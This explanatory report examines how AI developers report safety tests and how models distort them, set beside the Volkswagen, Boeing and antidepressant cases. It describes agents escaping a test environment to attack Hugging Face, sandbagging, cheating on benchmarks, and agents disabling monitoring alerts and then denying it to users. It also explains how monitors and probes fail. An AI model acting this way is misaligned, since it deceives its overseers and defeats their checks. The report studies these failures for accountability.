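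Stein-Perlman called the companies' reporting misleading. His evidence supports this in that readers could easily come away more confident than the results justify, but it doesn't establish that anyone intended to mislead them.

### California's case against OpenAI

California has made a more serious accusation, that OpenAI misled its customers and the public by assuring them that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state sued on November 16, and its accusation appears in the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

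California alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. California also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, identifies one of these as the requirement for continuous monitoring in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous abilities.

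If OpenAI did learn of the attack from its victim, a promise of constant oversight would be hard to defend. But "constant oversight" is the state's summary of what OpenAI promised, and the exact words will matter. "Monitoring" could mean several things. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many developers mainly use other AI systems to watch the models they test, or restrain the models through instructions. A customer who read about robust monitoring might have assumed that a person was doing it.

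The alleged assurances also concern how OpenAI ran its tests, not the scores it reported. California could win the case without showing that any system card contained a false or selectively reported result. The complaint's title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It does not cite the clause in SB 53 that forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although plaintiffs in California can use the unfair competition law to enforce other statutes.

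According to the state's complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint contrasts this figure with the "known attacks", which it says may be only a small part of the total. If the complaint is right, a regulator obtained information by questioning the company that was missing from the public reports.

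It's hard to know how alarming the number is without a definition of losing control, which could mean that an agent attacked a company or that it briefly reached a website it wasn't supposed to visit. Regulators' wording can also affect how serious the number seems, and the state's own descriptions vary. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes the Attorney General's office as calling the Hugging Face attack one of at least 80 "cyber incidents", which sounds worse than 80 losses of control during testing.

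The allegation about subpoenas, which are legal orders to provide information, bears more directly on what developers tell regulators in confidence. California says that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. It says the company provided a little public information, some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents only at a high level. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports the state's view that nobody knows the full scope of the problem because OpenAI hasn't answered the state's detailed questions.

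If the description is accurate, OpenAI withheld information that a regulator had specifically requested, which would be worse than leaving something out of a system card. But the description comes from the state, which is suing OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced the subpoena at the end of September, and the state sued about seven weeks later. Companies often dispute the scope of subpoenas and hand over documents in stages, so a limited response at that point could be obstruction or the start of an ordinary legal dispute.

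In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, says that the state appears to be singling the company out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He says that OpenAI has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the incidents and has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. He points to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI has published and to its stronger safeguards. These are relevant to the charge of secrecy, but they all came after the attack, so they can't show whether OpenAI's earlier assurances were accurate. He also doesn't explain the figure of 80 in the quoted statement.

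No court has ruled on California's claims. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were also seeking answers about the attack. Fischer's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* reports that Florida has separately accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings and deceiving users about the dangers of ChatGPT. Those claims are also unproven and mainly concern what OpenAI told the public. The number of lawsuits shows how many officials distrust the company's account, but it doesn't make any one allegation more likely to be true, especially when the allegations draw on the same incident.

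### Tesla's figures for European regulators

A case from the car industry shows more clearly what one company sent to regulators. "Full Self-Driving" is Tesla's AI system for controlling a car while a human driver pays attention. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading 'Full Self-Driving' safety data to European regulators*, published on June 15, 2026, used correspondence that the news agency obtained through public records requests.

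In November 2024, while seeking Dutch approval for the system, Tesla sent the road regulator, RDW, a link to its safety report and claimed that more use of the system "leads to safer roads". RDW approved the system in April 2026. A Tesla policy manager then asked Swedish regulators for similar approval and attached a presentation. The presentation claimed that Teslas using the system travelled more than seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver, and that the system could have saved 32,000 lives and prevented 1.9 million injuries.

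Reuters found that Tesla counted only crashes severe enough to set off an airbag in its own cars, but compared them with an American crash rate that included much milder accidents. If Teslas and other cars each had ten crashes over the same distance, and two in each group set off an airbag, comparing Tesla's two with the other cars' ten would make Teslas look five times safer than equally safe cars. Tesla also compared its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older and lacks newer safety features, so some of the difference would remain even if nobody used Tesla's driving system.

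The estimate of lives saved relied on the same comparison. Researchers told Reuters that it assumed Teslas would replace every vehicle in the United States, including freight trucks and motorcycles, and that each would be at least seven times safer than the vehicle it replaced.

Tesla didn't respond to Reuters' requests for comment. The criticism comes from journalists and traffic-safety researchers, and no court or regulator has endorsed it in the correspondence Reuters describes. It is still better supported than an untested allegation, because the documents show what Tesla sent and anyone can examine the comparison. The case is also a good example of misreporting without a false count, since the sevenfold claim would mislead even if every crash in Tesla's figures were real.

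It isn't clear that the figures affected either regulator. RDW said it doesn't rely on marketing claims or outside statistics. It said it ran its own tests on roads and test tracks and audited the data Tesla had collected during testing, but didn't say whether it had assessed the American statistics. The Swedish agency said it looks "beyond headline figures". Regulators of the most capable AI models often have less evidence beyond the figures that developers report.

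The Tesla case can't show how often OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind send regulators similar material. Tesla was seeking approval for a product on public roads, and its letters were open to records requests. A journalist could not use such a request to obtain an AI developer's confidential risk summary from California.

### When developers publish bad news

Developers have also disclosed results that could hurt them. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. A developer determined to avoid stronger safeguards would have had reason to give the model a lower rating. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude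 models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

OpenAI has also published unwelcome findings about its ability to supervise its models. In early October it reported that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. A month later it published research that found more capable models harder to supervise. The Associated Press reports that California's Attorney General cited both in his lawsuit.

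A company has little reason to invent findings like these, so outsiders can give them more weight than a reassuring score. Their publication also shows that at least some employees can get bad news past the company's lawyers and publicists. But companies can have reasons other than candor to publish. A victim or a researcher may be about to reveal the incident anyway, and a very high rating for hacking skill can advertise a model to security firms as well as warn the public about it. California's use of OpenAI's research gives companies a reason not to publish, since they now know that a prosecutor may quote similar findings.

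It is harder to work out from these disclosures how much remains undisclosed. Suppose one company has 10 bad results and publishes 9 of them, while another has 30 and also publishes 9. Outsiders can't tell from the published results alone which company is more honest. They would also need to know how many bad results each company had, and the less honest company is hiding that total.

Outsiders can sometimes estimate the total number of incidents with a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose independent researchers find 10 escapes by a company's agents, and 4 of them already appear in the company's public reports. If the 10 are a fair sample, the company has disclosed about 40% of its escapes, so if it has reported 20 altogether, the true total is around 50. This estimate would be rough, and it would make the company look more open than it is, because researchers are more likely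 to find large and noisy incidents, which the company is also more likely to report.

The method depends on evidence that the company doesn't control. An agent that breaks into another organisation may leave traces on that organisation's computers, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. A biology test that a developer runs privately and omits from its system card leaves no such traces. A developer's openness about break-ins is therefore weak evidence that it is open about test scores, because the victim could reveal a break-in that the developer withheld, but perhaps only the developer's own staff could reveal a withheld score.

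## How far have models themselves distorted their tests?

Staff can reveal a score that their company withheld, but if a model deceives its testers, there may be no accurate score to reveal. "Deception" covers several kinds of model behaviour, and the evidence is much better for some than for others. Experiments leave little doubt that models can underperform when someone trains or tells them to. Models also often recognise when they are being tested, and some cheat to raise their scores. In a few documented cases, models have hidden actions from the people and software monitoring them, though nobody has fully explained why. The public evidence is weakest for the behaviour that matters most to a regulator, which is a model choosing, without instruction, to hide a dangerous ability from its evaluators.

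### Underperforming when trained or told to

Getting a model to do worse on a test is not hard. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises a 2025 study that tested models on general knowledge and then asked them to reach a particular lower score. The models that reasoned well and followed instructions closely were the most prone to sandbagging. Weaker models can leave a pattern that a tester could look for. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), a small Llama model told to underperform chose the same two letters for about 58% of its answers. Stronger models may leave no such pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, when told to, could underperform without alerting even monitors built to catch sandbagging.

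These experiments measure what a model can do, but provide little evidence of what it is inclined to do. *Propensities Please* (2026), for example, gives a model harmless questions labelled as part of a fictional test of dangerous abilities. The instructions tell the model to underperform in secret and warn that a high score would lead the developer to modify it, so a model that underperforms is doing what it was told. The set-up is still useful for finding out whether testers could catch a model that sandbagged without being told to.

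Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tried to answer that question with a contest run by the UK AI Security Institute with the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models. It trained two to underperform under certain conditions, and gave some of the five harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, that might make an investigator suspicious. A second team, which didn't know how the first had trained the models, had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests. It could compare them with a weaker model that it knew was benign.

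The investigators first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal workings. They then had another 80 hours in which they could also train the models. The table gives their confidence that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | Confidence before training access | Confidence after training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
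| Oak | Sandbagging on one hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The investigators classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second, while coin tosses would have averaged 2.5. In each phase they caught one of the two sandbagging models, but a different one each time. After the first phase they recommended Cedar as the only model fit to deploy. They were also nearly certain that Yew was sandbagging, though it was a copy of their own benign comparison model, padded to look larger. They had expected a larger model to do better, so its ordinary mistakes looked deliberate. Taylor and colleagues think the investigators probably exaggerated their confidence because the rules of the game rewarded it.

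Some kinds of access helped much more than others. Reading answers and changing prompts mostly misled the investigators, since some benign models improved more than Cedar did when the prompt changed. They also used probes, simple classifiers that search a model's internal activity for signs of deception. The probes were right about Cedar on many tests, but they also reacted to harmless double negatives, and the investigators didn't trust the probes enough to act on the results.

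Training worked best. When the investigators fine-tuned Cedar on a single correct answer from a test, its score rose sharply. Later analysis showed that the same method would have raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 percentage points, but the investigators had run out of time to try it. Training on other tests restored Cedar's abilities but wouldn't have exposed a model like Oak that sandbagged selectively, so the correct answer had to come from the test in question.

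Fine-tuning sometimes improved benign models as well, in one case by 10 points, so it is better at restoring a hidden ability than at proving that a model was hiding it. A regulator may not need that proof. If she wants to know whether a model can help with a pathogen, she needs the restored score, whatever caused the lower one.

One team investigated ten models, including five from an easier practice round, so the results can't give a reliable detection rate. The two sandbagging models were also artificial. Taylor and colleagues say that they best represent a malicious developer that trains a model to fool evaluators, which would be developer misreporting carried out through the model. Sandbagging that arose by accident could be easier to catch, because the model might write down its plan, or harder, because it might resist retraining. Taylor and colleagues add that a developer could cause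 sandbagging unintentionally, for example through a shallow attempt at unlearning that hides dangerous knowledge without removing it.

### Recognising a test

A model can sandbag selectively only if it can tell a test from ordinary use. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (September 2025) describes joint work with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. In controlled tests, several companies' models showed behaviour consistent with scheming, which means pretending to share the developer's aims while pursuing others. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, and they behaved covertly less often when they did. A good result could therefore mean that a model was well behaved or that it had noticed the test.

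The problem had grown by the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In Apollo's tests of a near-final version, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a very high effort setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate rose to 50.6%. OpenAI found lower rates when it simulated ordinary coding work inside the company, with 9.6% for Astra and 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two sets of figures aren't comparable, because Apollo's scenarios are designed to elicit misbehavior and probably look more like tests. Both sets should be treated as minimums, since they count only what a model writes down and Astra writes out less of its reasoning than earlier models.

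Apollo had three days to test Astra and had access to its reasoning on only two of them. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra in either direction. OpenAI was more optimistic about its own simulation, in which Astra received 53% fewer serious misconduct flags than Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model had written that it suspected a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer. Suspicion that the models put in writing is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, but this result can't rule out an effect from unwritten suspicion.

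Evaluation awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated hacking challenges where someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 when the rules more clearly forbade going online. It often considered whether the environment was fake. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that it could harm nobody, the test would overstate the danger. The institute doesn't yet know how much this affected the result.

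All of these figures come from tests of models' behaviour, not their abilities. A model that recognises a biology exam may still answer as well as it can, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of Astra's ability scores are too low. It does suggest that a model with some reason to underperform would often know when to do so.

### Cheating for a higher score

Models have more often distorted ability tests by cheating to get higher scores. The clearest case comes from METR (2026), which tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time.

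METR detected Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In some tasks, the model exploited flaws in the test environment to get information it wasn't supposed to have, such as the expected answer. METR then had to decide how to count those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
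| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

An invented example shows why the choice matters. Suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks, solves 6 properly, fails 6 and cheats on 8. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards the 8 tasks, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Counting cheating as failure underrates the model if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

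METR could have published only the 11.3 hours from its standard method, but it published all three estimates and said it didn't consider any of them a robust measurement. It still had to judge whether Sol was dangerously capable at AI research. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Because the model's cheating had spoiled the independent measurement, METR had to rely more heavily on the developer's figures.

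Cheating had worse consequences in July 2026, when AI agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had been running the agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, on a difficult hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, says the aim was to get the answers to a benchmark test. METR thought the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's scoring worked. On either account, the agents attacked a real company while trying to do well on a test.

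OpenAI later tested models on the same temptation by giving them extremely hard ExploitGym problems and planting an easier but forbidden target nearby. At maximum effort and without its usual safeguards, Sol made a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI warns that the test covers only two planted targets and can't show that Astra would respect every boundary.

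A high score obtained by cheating could lead a regulator to require safeguards that a model doesn't need. This mistake is less dangerous than the one sandbagging would cause. But if a tester counts every cheated task as a failure and doesn't mention other ways to score them, the regulator can also underestimate the model.

### Hiding actions from monitors

Developers try to catch this kind of behaviour with AI monitors. Much of the monitors' success has depended on the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before they answer. The chain of thought matters especially for detecting sandbagging, because a wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the model could have answered correctly.

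OpenAI reports that Astra's chain of thought is a less reliable guide to its behavior than that of earlier models. Astra often writes less and leaves out incriminating details. It can also control its reasoning when asked. When OpenAI told models to follow a rule in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of medium-length passages, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. In some tests, telling Astra that a monitor was present led it to write less.

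OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so tasks that need a lot of written reasoning may remain possible to monitor. When OpenAI told Astra to carry out sabotage in secret, the model almost never escaped a very sensitive monitor that could see both its reasoning and its actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that the company's findings on evasion come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring.

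In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which nobody had given such an instruction. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) dates them to October 3 and 6. In the first, a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to build evaluation tasks and told it not to post messages in the company's chat system. The agent suppressed alerts meant for the security team and told the researcher only that it had sent no messages. In the second, an Astra agent removed a monitor while copying code, although another agent had told it never to do so. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, it said no. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), OpenAI's systems didn't automatically stop either agent or give either case the highest severity rating.

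These two cases are stronger evidence than the instructed tests, because both agents were doing ordinary work. But neither agent was hiding an ability, and it isn't clear that either was trying to avoid scrutiny. The first may have taken "no messages" too literally. The second had delegated the work to another agent and may have been wrong about what happened. OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation yet and plans experiments to separate excessive obedience from a tendency to evade monitoring. The first case is troubling for a regulator under either explanation, because the agent was building evaluations when it cut off the alerts.

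OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. Pachocki, its chief scientist, and colleagues reached this conclusion in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) after studying two warning signs: how much a model can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control the reasoning it writes. Better basic training improved the first, while reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, could increase the second. Both measures are imperfect. OpenAI no longer relies on written reasoning alone. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that begins with probes of a model's internal activity and passes cases through AI reviewers and investigators to human staff.

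The most alarming claims concern models that the public can't use. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely or written a false "cover story" for human monitors. Mills had more than two dozen sources, but she names none of them and doesn't say how many had seen the hidden reasoning. The article gives no transcripts or rates, and doesn't say whether researchers had instructed the models to hide anything. The company statements she quotes don't address the claim. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that the company might slow down or hold models back even to its own disadvantage. The claim fits the trend that OpenAI has published, so it deserves to be taken seriously, but outsiders can't check it.

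### Hiding a dangerous ability unprompted

The auditing game can't show that models would choose to hide a dangerous ability, because researchers trained its sandbagging models to underperform. Astra's success at sandbagging can't show this either, because Astra was asked to do it.

A 2024 study by Apollo Research comes closer. *Option-Order Randomisation* cites it as showing that some leading models underperformed strategically without being told to. The researchers tested arithmetic and gave the models a motive to underperform, in a document warning that the developer would remove the ability if scores were high. Taylor and colleagues describe scenarios like this as "crafted". The experiment shows that a model can conclude for itself that it should underperform once it has read the warning. Models may well come across similar information outside experiments, since developers publish their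 capability thresholds and what happens when a model crosses them.

More recent experiments, again in simulations, have found models falsifying records without being told to. In one of Apollo's tests, set in a research project on the welfare of AI models, Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000, and sometimes repeated the false claims when questioned. Anthropic looked for similar failures in simulated workplaces and describes agents that hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. But the UK AI Security Institute looked for unprompted sabotage of safety research by Astra and found none. These experiments tested whether models are honest about their work, and a model that falsifies a label may still answer every biology question as well as it can.

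METR expects that OpenAI would have noticed more systematic deception by Sol, because Sol cheated and hid misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI noticed and reported it. This argument has some force for Sol, but METR acknowledges that it gets weaker as models improve, because a later model that misbehaves much less may be either more trustworthy or better at avoiding detection. That concern applies to Astra, which misbehaves less than Sol and is harder to monitor.

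Convincing evidence that a model distorted its test would be that it performs a dangerous task in ordinary use, fails a similar task in a test without being told to fail, and passes the test after fine-tuning. An outsider who has only a system card can't check any of this.

### Selection by developers

Developers supplied much of this evidence, so they had some control over what the public learned. OpenAI ran many of the Astra tests itself and published the outside testers' findings in its own system card. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff reviewed METR's post on Sol, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

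OpenAI's September disclosure framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals more AI misadventures* says that they included fabricated information and instructions to conceal mistakes. OpenAI says that it aims to disclose cases that provide useful evidence about how such behaviour arises or where safeguards fail. That is a reasonable way to choose cases for teaching other researchers, but regulators can't use those cases to work out how often the behaviour occurs. Mother Jones, relaying an Axios report based on unnamed sources, says that tens of thousands of incidents are under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic, with most of the results unpublished. Many may be trivial or deliberately provoked in tests, but outsiders can't tell how many without the full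 records. California is already suing OpenAI, partly over its alleged silence.

At least one omission became public only because outsiders found it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had been almost inactive for a decade. OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

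Developers choose which cases to publish, and this could make deception look more or less common than it is. A developer might hold back its worst cases, or it might publish the strangest ones because they interest researchers. Counts are more useful when the total number of tasks is known. In OpenAI's simulation of coding work, for example, Astra received 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks and Sol received 73. But OpenAI chose the tasks and used its own monitor to assign flags, and a model that had learned to evade the monitor would also have lowered the count.

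## What happened in other industries where companies reported their own tests?

AI developers still hold most of the records that would show how accurately they report their tests. In some older industries, prosecutors, researchers or legislators eventually obtained the equivalent records, so outsiders can compare what companies knew with what they reported. Four cases are especially well documented: Volkswagen's diesel cars, Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, trials of antidepressant drugs, and pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

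### Volkswagen's diesel cars

A manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a new car in the United States, and California's Air Resources Board issues its own. Volkswagen applied for these by submitting its own emissions results. It also had to describe and justify any device that adjusted the emissions controls in response to conditions such as speed or temperature. American law already banned "defeat devices", which weaken the controls in normal driving without an accepted reason, and the EPA would not certify a car that had one. But the EPA depended on manufacturers to tell it what they had installed.

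Volkswagen admitted to cheating on US emissions tests in a statement of facts attached to its plea agreement with the US Justice Department. In 2006 its engineers were designing a diesel engine for the American market, and their supervisors realised that they couldn't build one that would meet strict new limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful exhaust gases, and still attract enough customers. The official test took place on rollers in a laboratory and followed a published sequence of speeds. Engineers adapted software from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, to recognise that sequence. The software ran the emissions controls properly during a test but cut them back on the road, where emissions rose to as much as 35 times the limit.

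Audi built a similar device into a larger engine that cleaned its exhaust with a urea solution. The device made the car use less of the solution on the road, so the tank could be smaller, which left more room in the boot, and drivers could go further between services.

Many people inside the company knew. Engineers objected in 2006, and a supervisor told them to continue and, in effect, not to get caught. In 2012, parts of the exhaust system began to fail, and engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on ordinary roads. They explained this to two supervisors, who each told them to destroy the document they had used in the explanation. The engineers then made the software better at recognising a test by having it check whether the steering wheel was being turned, because cars tested on rollers are not steered. Volkswagen installed this change in cars that customers already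 owned and told regulators that the update was an improvement.

Repeating the official test would not have exposed any of this. American regulators required checks on cars that had covered at least 50,000 miles, but these checks used the same laboratory rollers. The discovery came from a project with a different purpose. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, wanted to test American diesel cars to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible, according to a timeline by CAFEE (2019), an engine research centre at West Virginia University.

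The university's engineers rented two cars, borrowed a third from a private owner, and drove them around California in the spring of 2013. They carried a portable measuring system, which WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) describes as a scaled-down version of laboratory equipment. They also had two of the cars tested at the Air Resources Board's own laboratory. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, reported these results for nitrogen oxides:

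| Car | In the laboratory | On five road routes |
|---|---|---|
| A (a Volkswagen) | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B (a Volkswagen) | Just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C (another make) | No result reported | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on hilly roads |

Both the laboratory and road results were needed to show a problem. The laboratory results looked fine, and a manufacturer could have blamed the road results on a faulty car or instrument. But the same cars passed in the laboratory and failed on the road by a huge margin, the engineers had found no fault codes, and they had checked their portable equipment against the laboratory's. Thompson and colleagues did not name the manufacturers or accuse anyone of cheating, and they warned readers not to generalise from three cars.

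It then took regulators more than a year to get an explanation. Volkswagen employees told the Air Resources Board that driving patterns and technical problems could account for the difference. In January 2015 the board refused to certify Audi's larger engine until the company confirmed that it didn't have the same problem. Audi employees falsely assured the board of this on March 24, and the board approved the engine the next day. The board accepted the company's word even though it had a specific suspicion and the power to block sales.

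The scheme collapsed when regulators threatened not to certify the 2016 models. On August 19, 2015, a Volkswagen employee ignored his supervisors' instructions and told the board that some cars controlled their emissions differently on test rollers than on the road. The company formally admitted using the defeat device two weeks later, after employees had deleted documents. The deception had lasted about nine years, and cars with the software had been on sale for more than six years. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* says the agency announced a week after publicly accusing Volkswagen that it would start screening for defeat devices.

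This case is the closest precedent for the proposal to ban AI systems from deceiving evaluators before regulating anything else. The ban on defeat devices gave prosecutors a clear offence to charge, but it didn't help anyone discover the offence. The case also combines the two failures that can mislead an AI regulator. The manufacturer built the product to behave differently under test, as a sandbagging model would, and then submitted the results as if they described ordinary driving.

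### Boeing's 737 MAX

Boeing's case involved checks by its own employees, not a hidden switch. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American airliners, but it delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees, who act on the agency's behalf. These employees know the aircraft better than most outsiders could, but they work for the company that wants the certificate.

The 737 MAX had a new flight-control program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It could push the plane's nose down without pilot input if a sensor indicated that the plane might be about to stall (OPB, 2025). Boeing at first designed it to work only at high speeds, then extended it to low speeds, including those just after take-off.

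The FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group decided how much training pilots would need, and it relied on Boeing's specialists to explain what was new. The Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company* records Boeing's admission, in January 2021, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group about the range of speeds at which MCAS could operate. According to a Justice Department statement quoted in The Gate's *Boeing Charged With 737 MAX Airplane Fraud Conspiracy*, the group therefore deleted all information about MCAS from its final report, published in July 2017. U.S. airlines' manuals and training materials then also left out MCAS.

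An airline pilot who read those manuals would have had no reason to think anything was missing. The FAA had based its report on one incomplete account, and everyone else had based their documents on that report. Other Boeing staff had told the FAA officials who judged the plane's airworthiness about the wider speed range, but the information didn't reach the group that needed it to set the training.

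Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. The crashes killed 346 people. The training group learned how MCAS really worked only after the first crash, about 15 months after it had published its report.

A committee of the House of Representatives then investigated for 18 months. AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* says that the committee interviewed at least two dozen Boeing and FAA employees and examined about 600,000 pages of records. The records included a test result that Boeing had not given the FAA. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.

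Airlines had little chance of discovering the problem by flying the plane themselves. They had flown the 737 MAX for more than a year, but MCAS activated only in unusual conditions, and a wrong sensor reading was rarer still. The test pilot's result was only in Boeing's files, so investigators needed access to internal documents to find it.

Misreporting only partly explains the crashes. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists five factors from the committee's report: pressure to compete with Airbus, faulty technical assumptions, a culture of concealment, conflicts of interest among the employees who represented the FAA, and Boeing's influence over its regulator. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) adds that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. Better information would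 not have protected the public from those decisions. Individual guilt is also less clear than Boeing's admission suggests, because a jury acquitted one of the two technical pilots of fraud in 2022.

Under the 2021 agreement, Boeing avoided a trial by paying more than $2.5 billion and promising to improve its systems for preventing fraud. The Justice Department later determined that the company had broken that promise.

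### Antidepressant trials

Drug companies also test their own products, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has an advantage over most regulators. A company seeking approval for a drug must tell the FDA about its trials before they start, including the main outcome it will measure. It must then submit all the results to the FDA, whereas doctors see only what appears in medical journals.

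This difference let researchers measure how much companies' results had changed by the time they were published. For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner and colleagues (2008) obtained the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004. They got the reviews from the agency's website, through public records requests and from colleagues. The reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients, and the researchers searched the journals for each trial.

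| The FDA's view of the trial | Number | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

The FDA considered 38 of the 74 trials positive (51%). Of the 51 trials published in journals, 48 appeared positive (94%). A doctor who read every article would have concluded that these drugs succeeded in almost every trial, when nearly half the trials had failed to show a clear benefit.

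Unpublished trials account for about half of the gap. If the 51 published trials had all matched the FDA's conclusions, 37 of them, or 73%, would have been positive. So leaving out trials raised the positive share from 51% to 73%, and presenting 11 other published trials favourably raised it to 94%. Articles could make a failed trial look successful by emphasising a result other than the main outcome that the company had specified to the FDA.

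The published record also exaggerated how well the drugs worked. A drug's effect size is the difference between the average scores of the drug and placebo groups, divided by the spread of patients' scores. The average effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, an increase of 32%. For individual drugs, the increase ranged from 11% to 69%. Every drug still did better than a placebo when the researchers combined all of the FDA's data on it.

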